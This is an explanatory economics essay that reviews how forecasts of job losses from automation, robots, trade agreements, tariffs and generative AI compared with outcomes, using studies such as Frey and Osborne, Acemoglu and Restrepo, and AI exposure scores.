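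The 70 per cent line was arbitrary. Dispensing opticians, at 71 per cent, count in full towards the 47 per cent, while delivery drivers, at 69 per cent, do not count at all. Coelli and Borland (2019), in *Behind the headline number*, recalculated the total with other cut-offs, using slightly different employment figures:

| Cut-off | Share of jobs at high risk |
|---|---|
| 50% | 64% |
| 70% | 48% |
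| 90% | 31% |
| 95% | 17% |

Coelli and Borland, economists at the University of Melbourne, also doubted the labels. The researchers who assigned them had marked accountants and auditors as fully automatable, although accountants interview staff, interpret a company's results and design the systems that automate the bookkeeping. These researchers knew about machine learning but had only short descriptions of the jobs.

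Coelli and Borland found that, across all the occupations, jobs that needed more dexterity had higher probabilities of automation. Frey and Osborne had intended the dexterity ratings to have the opposite effect, because they had argued that machines struggle with fiddly manual work. The classifier's results also sometimes contradicted the labels used to train it. The workshop had labelled waiters as not automatable, but the classifier gave them a probability of 94 per cent, so they were counted in the 47 per cent.

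#### What could happen and what would happen

Frey and Osborne said they were estimating what machines could do. "We make no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated," they wrote. They left out wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, as well as any automation that takes over part of a job and frees the worker to do something else.

Frey and Osborne were less careful elsewhere. They suggested reading the probabilities as "a rough timeline", and wrote that high-probability occupations "are likely to be substituted by computer capital relatively soon". This is a vague forecast, with a horizon of "perhaps a decade or two". Seven years later, Frey told the New Statesman that the study was "the most methodologically solid prediction out there". Journalists misread the 47 per cent when they reported it as a forecast of job losses, but Frey and Osborne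 had given them some encouragement.

### How other economists got 9 per cent

Jobs within the same occupation can involve different tasks. One bookkeeper may enter figures alone all day, while another spends half the week with clients. In *The Risk of Automation for Jobs in OECD Countries*, Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016) tried to account for these differences by estimating the probability of automation for each worker's job.

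Arntz and colleagues used an international survey in which people described what they did at work. The survey recorded only broad occupational groups, so each American worker could belong to several of Frey and Osborne's occupations, all with different probabilities of automation. They estimated how these probabilities varied with workers' tasks, education, pay and other characteristics. They then gave more weight to the probabilities that best fitted the estimate, re-estimated, and repeated both steps until the weights stopped changing. The final estimate gave them a predicted probability for each worker.

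Using the same 70 per cent cut-off, Arntz and colleagues found that only 9 per cent of American workers were at high risk of automation. The average for 21 rich countries was also 9 per cent, ranging from 6 per cent in South Korea and Estonia to 12 per cent in Germany and Austria. Arntz and colleagues attributed the difference from Frey and Osborne's estimate to the amount of contact with other people in supposedly automatable jobs. Frey and Osborne had given retail salespeople a 92 per cent probability of automation, but only 4 per cent of them did jobs with neither group work nor face-to-face contact. Bookkeeping clerks had a probability of 98 per cent, but only 24 per cent of them did such jobs.

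The 9 per cent estimate also has a weakness, because averaging within broad occupational groups can hide jobs at high risk. Suppose a group contains equal numbers of clerks, with a probability of 95 per cent, and managers, with a probability of 35 per cent. If the survey cannot distinguish them well, the predictions for both move towards the average of 65 per cent. No job is then above the cut-off, so the share at high risk falls from half to zero, although no job has become safer. Coelli and Borland thought this averaging explained most of the gap between 47 and 9 per cent. A later OECD study used narrower occupational groups and still put only 10 per cent of American jobs at high risk, so averaging may not be the whole explanation.

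Arntz and colleagues started from Frey and Osborne's probabilities, which were based on 70 labels recording one workshop's opinion of what machines could do. A government that chose the lower figure of 9 per cent because it seemed more careful was still relying on that opinion. The 9 per cent was also not a forecast of job losses because, as Arntz and colleagues pointed out, firms might not buy the machines, workers might switch to other tasks, and cheaper products could increase demand for labour.

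### What happened to the occupations at risk

If Frey and Osborne's probabilities were a useful guide to automation, employment should at least have grown more slowly in the occupations they rated as risky. They did not forecast total employment, but the test is still fair because it compares occupations with one another.

Coelli and Borland compared Frey and Osborne's automation probabilities with employment growth in 701 occupations between 2013 and 2018. Employment grew by about 7 per cent in the high-risk occupations and 11 per cent in the others, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The relationship was clearer when they used the exact probabilities instead of a cut-off for high risk. An occupation with a probability of 100 per cent would have grown about 6.6 percentage points less than one with a probability of zero. But the probabilities accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variation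 in growth between occupations.

Even this small success mostly disappeared when Coelli and Borland also sorted the occupations into routine and non-routine work, as Autor, Levy and Murnane's task model had done ten years earlier. Routine office and sales jobs grew by about 1 per cent over the five years, while other groups grew by 11 or 12 per cent. Once Coelli and Borland allowed for this difference, the estimated effect of Frey and Osborne's probabilities fell by more than half and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The classifier had the direction right, but economists could have predicted job growth as well with the older division between routine and non-routine work.

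The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that favours faster automation, extended the comparison to the end of 2021. ITIF's *Oops* reports a correlation of −0.26 between risk and job growth, again in the expected direction but weak. Employment of insurance underwriters, to whom Frey and Osborne gave a 99 per cent probability of automation, grew by 16.4 per cent. Employment of recreational therapists, whom they considered the safest, fell by 8.9 per cent.

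ITIF criticised Frey and Osborne for a claim they had not made, that technology would probably eliminate 47 per cent of jobs. It also called underwriters the occupation at greatest risk, when telemarketers topped the list.

#### Measuring automation itself

Employment can change for reasons unrelated to automation, so Scholl and Hanson (2019) studied automation directly in *Testing the Automation Revolution Hypothesis*. They used 1,505 expert reports on how automated 832 types of job were between 1999 and 2019. Pay, employment and two published measures of vulnerability to automation together explained about 15 per cent of the variation in automation. The 25 most useful O*NET job features explained about 55 per cent, and the vulnerability measures added little to them. The best single predictor was whether the speed of equipment set the pace of the work, a job feature that long predates machine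 learning.

Scholl and Hanson found no increase in the average level of automation over the twenty years, and no change in the kinds of job being automated. As far as they could tell, jobs that became more automated did not lose pay or employment as a result. However, Hanson acknowledged in *Automation*, on Overcoming Bias, that the experts' standards may have changed. If a level of automation that seemed high in 1999 seemed only moderate in 2019, automation could have increased a great deal without affecting the ratings.

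Michael Handel, a sociologist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, collected the occupations that well-known writers on automation had used as examples, and compared their growth in 1999–2009 and 2008–18 with the Bureau's projections for 2019–29. If robots and AI had started a new era, these occupations should have begun to do worse than before. Handel found little sign of this in either the records or the projections. Employment rose in many of the occupations between 2008 and 2018, according to a summary in *AI Hasn't Been So Bad for Jobs*.

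Handel's test favored the people he was checking, because he used examples they had chosen. But he could not always separate the effects of the new technology from those of older influences such as online shopping. The Bureau's projections also deserve less weight than the records, because it had failed to predict most of the occupational declines between 1988 and 2000.

#### Ten years on

Frey and Osborne's "decade or two" ends between about 2023 and 2033, so the tests that ended in 2018 and 2021 were early. They are evidence against the claim that machines would replace high-risk workers "relatively soon", but they cannot rule out heavy losses later. The number of bank tellers held up for decades after cash machines arrived and then fell sharply, which is a reason not to judge the forecast too quickly.

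By 2024 the first of the two decades was over, and employment had fallen in some high-risk occupations and grown in others. The number of telemarketers had dropped by more than half since 2013, and the number of bank tellers by about a third. The number of cashiers had fallen slightly. Heavy truck drivers, with a 79 per cent probability of automation, had increased from about 1.6 million to 2 million, and accountants and auditors, at 94 per cent, from 1.1 million to 1.4 million. The number of personal care aides, at 74 per cent, had nearly doubled by 2018.

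The estimate for truck drivers failed because the technology was late. Frey and Osborne expected transport to be automated partly because driverless cars were being developed, but driverless trucks were still rare in 2024. For accountants, the more likely mistake was assuming that software that does the calculations can do the whole job.

About 161 million Americans had jobs in 2024, some 17 million more than in 2013, and unemployment averaged 4 per cent. The 47 per cent was therefore wrong if read as a forecast of mass unemployment within ten years. Frey and Osborne's assumption that creative work would remain hard for computers for decades also looks doubtful, because by the end of 2022 anyone could use online programs to write essays and make pictures.

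### Industrial robots

Scholl and Hanson averaged over the whole American labour market. In *No Recent Automation Revolution*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson allowed that automation might still have effects in narrow groups, "like jobs that use robots". Two other economists had been studying those jobs and found clear losses.

In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo studied industrial robots, the programmable machines that weld, paint and assemble products in factories, by comparing 722 commuting zones between 1990 and 2007. They measured exposure as Autor, Dorn and Hanson had done for Chinese imports, but used the number of robots each industry had added per thousand workers. Zones that made cars were therefore much more exposed than zones that made furniture. Their instrument was the number of robots installed by the same industries in five European countries.

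Acemoglu and Restrepo found that one additional robot per thousand workers reduced the share of people with jobs by about 0.4 percentage points in an exposed zone, compared with other zones, and reduced wages by about 0.8 per cent. The national effect was about half as large, because robots also made goods cheaper for buyers in the rest of the country. Each robot cost 3.3 jobs by this national estimate. American employers had added roughly 120,000 robots:

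120,000 × 3.3 = about 400,000 jobs

The estimated job loss from robots was about 0.3 per cent of American employment, and at most a fifth of the estimated loss from Chinese competition. A national forecaster could have ignored it without making a serious error. But carmakers used nearly two fifths of the robots, so the losses fell heavily on Detroit and other places in the industrial Midwest. Frey and Osborne's estimate covered more than a hundred times as many jobs but was not broken down by place. If they had multiplied their probabilities by each town's mix of occupations, they would have flagged almost everywhere, because every town has cashiers, cooks and office clerks.

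#### Objections to the robot estimates

As in the China studies, the national figure is less certain than the local one. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of trade between zones to estimate the national total from local losses. If robots created more jobs elsewhere than the model allows for, the estimate of 400,000 lost jobs is too high.

The importance of car making raises another doubt, because Detroit's manufacturers were losing customers to Japanese companies in these years and might have cut jobs even without robots. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that their results held when they separated car making from other industries, and that the exposed zones had not been falling behind before 1990. Their evidence is therefore stronger than a simple comparison of Detroit with the rest of the country, although much of it still comes from a handful of industries.

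The Economic Policy Institute's *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression* objects to using such findings to explain weak wage growth. It accepts that technology changes jobs but denies that automation has been unusually fast since the mid-2000s. ITIF, which would like more automation, also pointed to slow productivity growth since 2013. If machines had been replacing workers on a large scale, output per worker should have risen quickly. The slow growth is good evidence against large-scale automation across the country, but the loss of a few hundred thousand jobs in car towns would hardly affect national productivity figures.

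Studies of other countries have found smaller effects on total employment. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels compared industries in 17 rich countries and found that robots raised productivity without clearly reducing total hours worked, though low-skilled workers' share of those hours fell. In Germany, which has far more robots per worker than the United States, Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues estimated that each robot eliminated about two manufacturing jobs but that new service jobs offset the loss. Most German factory workers kept their jobs, often by taking on different tasks for the same employer. Manufacturers adjusted by hiring fewer young people.

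Comparisons of firms can make robots look better for workers than they are. Acemoglu, Restrepo and Claire Lelarge found that French manufacturers that bought robots later employed more people, but also took business from competitors that had not bought any, which then cut jobs. When the researchers counted both groups, greater use of robots was associated with lower employment. A forecaster who studied only the firms that bought robots would have predicted a gain in jobs.

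#### A forecast from the robot estimates

Acemoglu and Restrepo's main results describe the past, but an early version of their paper, from 2017, also contained a conditional forecast. They used a consulting firm's most aggressive scenario, in which the world's stock of robots would quadruple between 2015 and 2025. They calculated that the United States would then add about five robots per thousand workers, and that the share of Americans with jobs would be 0.9 to 1.8 percentage points lower than otherwise.

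The number of robots in the world rose from about 1.6 million in 2015 to 4.7 million in 2024, slightly less than triple, and China installed most of the new ones. In the United States the increase was closer to one robot per thousand workers than to five. The employment forecast remains untested because the increase it assumed did not occur. The consultants overestimated how fast companies would buy robots.

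## Whether trade forecasts improved, 2004 to 2026

Governments kept using general equilibrium models after the NAFTA forecasts missed most of the growth in trade. By the 2000s the models had better data and covered more countries, and new trade agreements let economists check whether the forecasts had improved. Most of these checks compare predicted and actual trade in each industry. They don't measure jobs, but forecasters need to know which industries will face more imports to know which workers are at risk.

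### Four agreements after NAFTA

Kehoe and colleagues tested the standard model of the Global Trade Analysis Project (GTAP), a research network whose model many governments use. They set up the model with 2004 data and removed all tariffs in it between the two partners in each agreement. They then compared the predicted change in each industry's trade with actual growth from 2002 to 2015, giving more weight to industries that traded more. They also tested the simple rule based on little-traded products that they had devised for NAFTA.

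| Exports | Correlation, GTAP model | Correlation, simple rule |
|---|---|---|
| United States to Australia | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Australia to United States | −0.14 | 0.53 |
| United States to Chile | 0.08 | 0.55 |
| Chile to United States | 0.03 | 0.48 |
| China to Chile | 0.14 | 0.61 |
| Chile to China | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| China to New Zealand | −0.36 | 0.61 |
| New Zealand to China | −0.09 | 0.48 |
| Average | 0.00 | 0.49 |

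On average, the model's forecasts did not help predict which industries would grow, and the rule was more accurate in all eight cases. But with a correlation of 0.49, the rule accounted for only about a quarter of the variation between industries.

Kehoe and colleagues ran these simulations years after the agreements, so the results are not the forecasts that governments published, although officials had used the same model for several of the agreements. Outside events also affected trade. Petroleum rose from 1.9 to 33.6 per cent of American exports to Chile because hydraulic fracturing had greatly increased American oil production. The value of Australian beef sold to the United States rose mainly because beef prices rose, partly as a result of mad cow disease. Kehoe and colleagues left out both industries, but smaller shocks must have affected many of the others. The simulations also left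 out other trade agreements that some of the countries signed in these years.

The rule's task was easier than the model's. Trade that starts very small can double quickly even without tariff cuts, so the rule may predict growth that the agreements did not cause. This makes it useful for predicting where imports will rise, but less useful to a government deciding whether to sign an agreement.

#### Newer models

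Kehoe and colleagues also tested Caliendo and Parro's newer model against NAFTA, and again found an average correlation of about zero between its predictions and the actual outcomes. Much of the failure came from trade between Canada and Mexico, which is only about 1 per cent of trade within NAFTA. Without it, the average rises to 0.27, slightly above the rule's 0.24. The newer model did best on American exports to Mexico, with a correlation of 0.54, but the correlation was −0.17 for Mexican exports to the United States, the trade that most threatened American factory workers.

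Fox and colleagues got correlations of 0.9 or more for NAFTA, but their test was easier. They used eight broad industries instead of 20, left out trade between Canada and Mexico, and pooled the other countries' trade. Their estimates of barriers other than tariffs came from 1999 to 2001, after NAFTA had taken effect, so nobody could have used them to make a forecast in 1992.

### The agreement with South Korea

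In 2007 the US International Trade Commission forecast how an agreement with South Korea would change trade in 38 industries. The agreement took effect in 2012. Rosnick and Baker (2016), in *Trade and Jobs*, checked the forecasts and concluded that the commission had misidentified the winning and losing industries. Both worked at the Center for Economic and Policy Research, a left-leaning Washington think tank. They were sceptical of trade models and published their study while Congress was preparing to consider another agreement, the Trans-Pacific Partnership.

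To estimate what would have happened without the agreement, Rosnick and Baker assumed that each industry's trade would keep growing or shrinking as it had between 2006–08 and 2009–11. This is a poor counterfactual because the global financial crisis fell in the middle. If an industry's exports halved in the recession, the method projects that they would have halved again, so an ordinary recovery looks like a large forecasting error.

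They then estimated how much actual trade changed for each 1 per cent change the Commission had predicted. The figure should be near 1 if the forecasts were accurate and near 0 if they were useless. For exports, the two versions of the estimate that limited the influence of extreme cases gave almost exactly 0, with margins of error small enough to rule out 1. For imports, one of four versions gave 0.7, which is statistically different from 0 and compatible with 1, but Rosnick and Baker do not discuss it. The other three were too imprecise to distinguish accurate forecasts from useless ones. Their conclusion is therefore better supported for exports than for imports, which matter more for job displacement.

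The US trade deficit with South Korea rose from $13.2 billion in 2011 to $28.3 billion in 2015. Rosnick and Baker accept that the agreement may not have caused this rise, but the rise was far larger than the effects in the Commission's model. In that model, the Commission assumed that the agreement would not affect total demand or employment through the trade balance.

Economists still disagreed about how to model employment. One team predicted that the Trans-Pacific Partnership would raise American GDP by 0.5 per cent by 2030. Another, which allowed weaker demand to reduce employment, predicted that it would lower GDP by 0.54 per cent and eliminate 448,000 jobs by 2025. The United States withdrew in January 2017, so neither forecast can be tested.

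### What a low correlation means

Adão, Costinot and Donaldson (2024), in *Putting Quantitative Models to the Test*, argue that checks like these confuse whether a model can predict how trade will change with whether it correctly estimates the part of the change that a tariff causes. Suppose a model correctly predicts that a tariff will raise the price of taxed goods by 10 per cent, while other events push individual prices up or down by 50 per cent at random. The correlation between predicted and actual price changes will be low, but across thousands of goods, the prices of taxed goods will still rise by about 10 per cent more than the rest on average.

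Adão and colleagues therefore tested whether the gap between predicted and actual changes was related to the tariffs. If a model gets the tariffs' effect right, the gap reflects only other events, and it should not be systematically larger or smaller for goods with higher tariffs. They applied this test to a model of the 2018–19 trade war, in which the United States raised tariffs on China and other countries, and several of them retaliated. Pablo Fajgelbaum and colleagues had used the model to estimate the American loss at $7.2 billion, or 0.04 per cent of GDP.

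Adão and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.04 between the model's predictions and the outcomes across 24,193 changes in prices and tariff revenues. They could not reject the estimated loss, but this is weak support for it, because the test's margin of error was about 0.45 per cent of GDP either way, more than ten times the loss itself. They could reject some of the model's predictions when they tested import prices, export prices and tariff revenues separately. Fajgelbaum's team had fitted the model to data from the trade war, so this was a test of the model rather than of a forecast made in advance.

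The correlation of zero in the GTAP results shows that a government could not have used the model to decide which industries would need help, but it does not prove that the model's estimates of the agreements' effects were wrong.

### The tariffs of 2018 and 2019

Forecasts about tariff increases are easier to check than forecasts about most trade agreements, because tariff increases often take effect within weeks. In standard theory, when a country that buys as much as the United States imposes a tariff, foreign sellers may cut their prices and so bear part of it. President Trump went further and said that China was paying the tariffs.

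Economists measure who pays a tariff with pass-through, the share of the tariff that shows up in the price the importer pays. If a $100 product faces a 20 per cent tariff and the importer pays $120 in total, pass-through is 100 per cent. If the importer pays $116, it is 80 per cent. VoxChina's *Tariff Passthrough at the Border and at the Store* summarises work by three teams that found nearly complete pass-through in 2018–19. Gita Gopinath and Brent Neiman, who had worked on one of these studies, later put it at 80 per cent, according to UChicago News' *Who's really paying for the Trump administration tariffs?* Either figure means Americans paid most of the tariffs.

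Prices in shops rose less, which suggests that retailers accepted lower profits. American exporters were also less able than Chinese exporters to keep their prices up when faced with tariffs. According to the study's abstract, quoted in *Will Trump team learn from its mistakes* (Jayakumar, 2025), American exporters cut their prices significantly on goods that faced retaliation.

#### Jobs

In March 2018 the Trade Partnership, a consultancy that has worked for business groups opposed to tariffs, forecast that new tariffs on steel and aluminium would create about 33,000 jobs in metal industries and eliminate about 179,000 elsewhere, mostly because other firms would pay more for metal. Aaron Flaaen and Justin Pierce later studied the wider set of tariffs and found that manufacturing industries gained a little employment from protection but lost more from more expensive supplies and foreign retaliation.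 Their finding supports the forecast of a net loss but does not confirm its size, because they compared industries with one another.

Autor, Dorn and Hanson, with Anne Beck, compared places, as they had for Chinese imports, and found that American tariffs had neither raised nor lowered employment in places whose industries they protected. Retaliatory foreign tariffs reduced employment in the places they hit, mainly in farming, and government payments to farmers made up for only part of the loss. American tariffs therefore did not reverse the China shock in the places it had harmed. A factory that closed in 2003 had usually lost its workers, suppliers and customers long before the tariffs began in 2018.

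### The tariffs of 2025

In April 2025 Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. According to Infometrics' *US growth revised lower, economy could be headed for stagflation* (2025), the Budget Lab at Yale University expected unemployment to be 0.57 percentage points higher at the end of the year than it would have been without the tariffs, with 770,000 fewer people in work. The table compares forecasts made that April with the outcomes.

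| | Forecast in April 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in 2025 | 0.8% (Wall Street Journal survey of economists) | About 2.3% |
| Consumer prices | At least 2.1% higher because of tariffs (Budget Lab) | Inflation of 2.7%, the same as in late 2024 |
| Unemployment, late 2025 | 0.57 points higher because of tariffs (Budget Lab) | Up from 4.1% to about 4.5% |

The growth figures come from GlobeSt's *Economy defies expectations but faces new risks* (2026). They are directly comparable, but the figures in the other two rows are not, because the Budget Lab estimated differences from a counterfactual. Unemployment rose by nearly as much as the tariffs alone were forecast to raise it, but cuts in federal employment and other changes could also have contributed.

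#### Tariffs that never fully arrived

Part of the error came from assuming that the government would collect the tariffs it announced. Gopinath and Neiman (2025), in *The Incidence of Tariffs*, found that actual rates were about half the official ones because of exemptions, shipping delays and gaps in enforcement. In September the official average was 27 per cent and the actual average was 14 per cent. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal (2026) found that 57 per cent of imports still entered duty-free in December, and that few countries except China had retaliated.

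A rough calculation separates this error from errors about the economy. In January 2025 the economists in the Wall Street Journal's survey had expected growth of 2 per cent, according to Economist Writing Every Day's *How Good Were 2025 Forecasts?* By April they had cut this by 1.2 points. If the whole cut was due to the announced tariffs, and tariffs half as high do half the damage:

Expected growth with the actual tariffs: 2.0 − 0.6 = 1.4 per cent

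Error due to the tariffs: 1.4 − 0.8 = 0.6 points

Error about the economy: 2.3 − 1.4 = 0.9 points

By this estimate, more than half of the error would have remained even if the economists had known the actual tariff rate. An April forecast in FXStreet's *US economic outlook* (2025) supports this. It assumed an average tariff of 15 per cent, very close to the actual rate, but still predicted that the economy would start shrinking in the third quarter, when growth turned out to be strong.

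Firms had limited the damage by stocking up before the tariffs took effect. The drug company Eli Lilly alone shipped $42.3 billion of ingredients from Ireland in the first four months of 2025, according to The Irish Times (2026). Rising share prices also encouraged wealthier households to spend, and Congress cut taxes. In Advisor Perspectives' *What We Got Wrong In 2025* (2025), the bank Northern Trust listed "Tariffs will upend economic activity" among its failed predictions.

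#### Prices

Tariffs may have raised prices even though inflation did not change, because inflation might otherwise have fallen. Conversable Economist's *Tariffs and Inflation* (2026) gives a simple upper estimate. Imports are about 14 per cent of the economy, so an average tariff of 10 per cent, passed on in full, would add 1.4 per cent to prices. Inflation without tariffs would then have been only 1.3 per cent, which is hard to believe. Businesses probably absorbed much of the cost, at least for a time.

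American businesses paid most of the 2025 tariffs at the border. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal put pass-through to import prices at 90 per cent, and Gopinath and Neiman put it at 92 per cent in the published version of their study. Economists who expected 2025 to resemble 2018–19 were therefore right about who would pay at the border. Shop prices had responded less than import prices in 2018–19, which should have made forecasters more cautious about predicting a sudden jump in inflation.

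#### Manufacturing jobs

Trump predicted in April 2025 that jobs and factories would "come roaring back", but gave no number or date. Manufacturing employment instead fell to a low in December 2025. It then rose by 117,000, or about 1 per cent, by November 2026, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures reported by the Chinese newspaper National Business Daily (每日经济新闻, 2026).

Even this modest recovery is uncertain. Chinn (2026), in *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?*, points out that figures from the payroll company ADP show almost no growth, and that the official count of production workers has barely recovered. It is also unclear whether tariffs caused the recovery, because tariff policy changed during it. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind many of the tariffs did not authorise them. There has been no manufacturing boom, but the large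 rise in unemployment that some people feared has not happened either. Smith (2026), in *November Jobs Report*, notes that national unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November 2026, half a percentage point lower than a year earlier.

### Which forecasts got better

Forecasts of who pays a tariff at the border have clearly improved, because economists measured the effect in 2018–19 and the result roughly held in 2025, when the tariffs were much larger. Estimates of the effect on national income are probably still reasonable for small changes in tariffs, but the test by Adão and colleagues shows that the data can confirm little. Forecasts of growth in the year after a large change are still unreliable. Forecasters can at least make these forecasts easier to check by stating which tariffs they assume, as the Budget Lab did when it estimated the effect of the 2 April tariffs separately from that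 of all the 2025 tariffs.

Predictions of which industries will gain or lose trade show little sign of improvement, at least with the standard model that governments use. Progress on where jobs are lost has come mainly in measuring the losses afterward. Economists can now measure a tariff's effect on employment county by county, but their main local results on the 2018–19 tariffs came out years after the tariffs took effect. Adão and colleagues tested a trade-war model's predictions for different industries and states and could not reject them, which is encouraging. But state-level results are too broad to show what happens in a single farming county or factory town, and the headline forecasts of April 2025 gave only national totals.

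## Forecasts of AI's effect on jobs, 2023 to 2026

After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, researchers began estimating how AI would change employment. They rated tasks, calculated productivity gains and surveyed experts. Executives also made predictions, usually with less explanation. Many of the resulting numbers measure something other than jobs, so they are hard to compare without knowing how the forecasters produced each one.

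### Exposure scores

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) rated 19,265 tasks from O*NET by whether a language model, alone or with extra software, could at least halve the time needed without making the result worse. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. Anthropic and most later researchers have used these scores or tried to improve them.

The results depend heavily on how much weight is given to tasks that need extra software. Suppose a job has ten equally important tasks. A language model alone can halve the time for two of them, it can do the same for another four with extra software, and it cannot help much with the rest. The job's exposure is 20 per cent if tasks that need extra software count for nothing, 40 per cent if they count half, and 60 per cent if they count in full.

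"GPTs are GPTs" (2023) estimates that 19 per cent of American workers are in occupations with at least half of their tasks exposed to large language models. This figure, the paper's best-known result, gives half weight to tasks that would be exposed only if companies built additional software on top of the models. Using human ratings, the share is 3 per cent if these tasks are left out and 49 per cent if they count in full. The range is this wide because nobody knew in early 2023 how much of the software companies would build.

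The human raters knew language models well but had little experience of most of the jobs, which was also a weakness of Frey and Osborne's workshop. An early version of GPT-4 also rated the tasks, and its ratings matched the human ones about two thirds of the time. Eloundou and colleagues did not predict timing or job losses.

#### What usage data change

Anthropic's March 2026 measure, "observed exposure", counts a task only if people use Claude for it at work. Tasks that Claude does on its own get full weight, and tasks where it assists a person get half. Computer programmers score highest, at 75 per cent, and data entry keyers score 67 per cent. About 30 per cent of workers, including cooks and lifeguards, are in occupations that score zero. The measure excludes authorising drug refills, which Eloundou and colleagues had rated as fully exposed, because Anthropic had not seen Claude do it.

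The new measure is closer to what employers are doing, but it covers only one company's customers. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) points out that usage records like these reflect the people who use the platform they come from. Someone who does the same work with ChatGPT does not appear in them.

The score also still depends on judgements made in 2023. According to *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026), a task scores zero if it makes up less than 0.0025 per cent of Claude traffic, or if Eloundou and colleagues rated it below 0.5. A task they thought impossible for a language model would therefore score zero even if thousands of people now used Claude for it. This has mattered little so far, because such tasks account for only 3 per cent of Claude's recorded use, but it could matter more as AI improves. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026) warns that such a score cannot serve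 as independent evidence of adoption, because it is partly based on theoretical exposure.

Other researchers have tried to replace the 2023 ratings. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) gives data entry keyers and information security analysts lower scores than Eloundou and colleagues did, but gives market research analysts similar or higher ones.

### From exposed tasks to productivity

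Daron Acemoglu, who had studied industrial robots with Restrepo, used exposure scores to estimate AI's effect on the whole American economy in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of work that AI would affect by the average cost saving on that work to get the gain in total factor productivity, which is the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and equipment.

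He began with Eloundou and colleagues' finding that AI could affect about 20 per cent of tasks. He then assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for 23 per cent of those within ten years:

0.20 × 0.23 = 0.046, or 4.6 per cent of tasks

The 23 per cent came from a study of computer vision, not language models. For the cost saving, Acemoglu used experiments on writing with ChatGPT and on AI assistants in customer service. In a newspaper column, *Don’t Believe the AI Hype*, he explained that these implied a 27 per cent saving in labour costs. Labour makes up a little over half of the total cost of the tasks, so the overall saving was 14.4 per cent:

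0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66 per cent over ten years

That is less than 0.07 per cent a year. If firms found it profitable to use AI for half of the exposed tasks instead of 23 per cent, and nothing else changed, the gain would more than double:

0.20 × 0.50 × 0.144 = 0.0144, or 1.44 per cent over ten years

Doubling all three numbers would raise the result eightfold, to 5.3 per cent. This helps explain how forecasters could disagree so widely while using the same theory. Goldman Sachs, for example, predicted that AI would add 7 per cent to global GDP over ten years, according to Walsh's *A new look at the economics of AI*.

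Sources report different figures for Acemoglu's result. An April 2024 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), gave 0.71 per cent, or less than 0.55 per cent after allowing for tasks that are harder for AI to learn. MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports his estimate for GDP, 1.1 to 1.6 per cent over ten years, which is higher because it includes the effect of extra investment.

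*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique on the website LessWrong, objects that Acemoglu's paper claims to cover all of AI's effects on the economy but leaves out the most important ones. Acemoglu set aside the possibility that AI would transform scientific research because he thought this unlikely within ten years. That assumption looks much weaker in late 2026 than it did in 2024.

#### Why low productivity does not mean few job losses

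Acemoglu's calculation does not estimate AI's effect on the number of jobs. A cost saving counts the same whether AI replaces a worker or helps one, and replacing a worker may save little. If a firm replaces an employee who costs $50,000 a year with software that costs $48,000, one job disappears but the firm saves only $2,000. AI could therefore displace many workers even if a forecast of slow productivity growth is correct.

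#### Later estimates

The Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) combines Acemoglu's framework with an adoption timeline based on the spread of earlier technologies. It projects that AI will raise productivity and GDP by 1.5 per cent by 2035 and 3.7 per cent by 2075.

Anthropic applied the same type of framework to records of how people use Claude. The blog post *AI Economics* (2026) estimates 0.7 to 1.8 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, compared with Acemoglu's 0.06. Over ten years, this range adds up to a gain of about 7 to 20 per cent. The estimate is probably too high for exposed work in general, because people tend to give Claude the tasks it does well. The OECD's estimate for countries with high exposure is 0.4 to 1.3 points a year.

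Acemoglu has barely changed his forecast. Digital Today reported in May 2026 that he still expected only a slight rise in productivity, though he was watching AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. A month later, Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, again put Acemoglu's estimate at about 0.55 per cent over a decade. He based his estimate of cost savings on experiments with early chatbots, which could draft a memo or suggest a reply but could not complete a day's work on their own. Agents save more than those chatbots did, but his low figure could still prove right if firms are slow to adopt them.

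### What economists expected in the 2026 survey

The survey by Karger and colleagues is the most detailed record of what economists expect from AI. It ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026, and respondents took about eight hours to complete it. Of the 69 economists surveyed, 43 worked on growth and technology, 24 worked on AI, and two were in a separate group of well-known economists.

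Respondents first considered what AI would be able to do by the end of 2030. A capability counted only if AI could match a human professional's reliability at no greater cost, but it did not have to be in use. The table gives part of each scenario and the average probability economists assigned to that scenario.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Does half of freelance jobs that take a person a day | Does almost all freelance jobs that take up to five days | Matches or beats every freelance engineer |
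| Research | Reviews literature well but rarely solves hard problems | Makes rapid advances in laboratories with human assistants | Does years of research in days, weeks or months |
| Household robots | Load dishwashers slowly in some homes | Load them as fast as most people in any US home | Do kitchen chores and fix the plumbing faster than most people |
| Probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

The other groups gave similar answers. Forecasters with a record of high accuracy put the probability of rapid progress at 12.6 per cent, and the public put it at 18.1 per cent.

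The economists' median forecasts were as follows, with GDP growth averaged over the five years before each date:

| | No scenario assumed | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation, 2030 | 61.0% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 59.3% |
| Labour force participation, 2050 | 58.3% | 59.2% | 57.0% | 55.0% |
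| Unemployment, 2030 | 5% | 5% | 5% | 6% |

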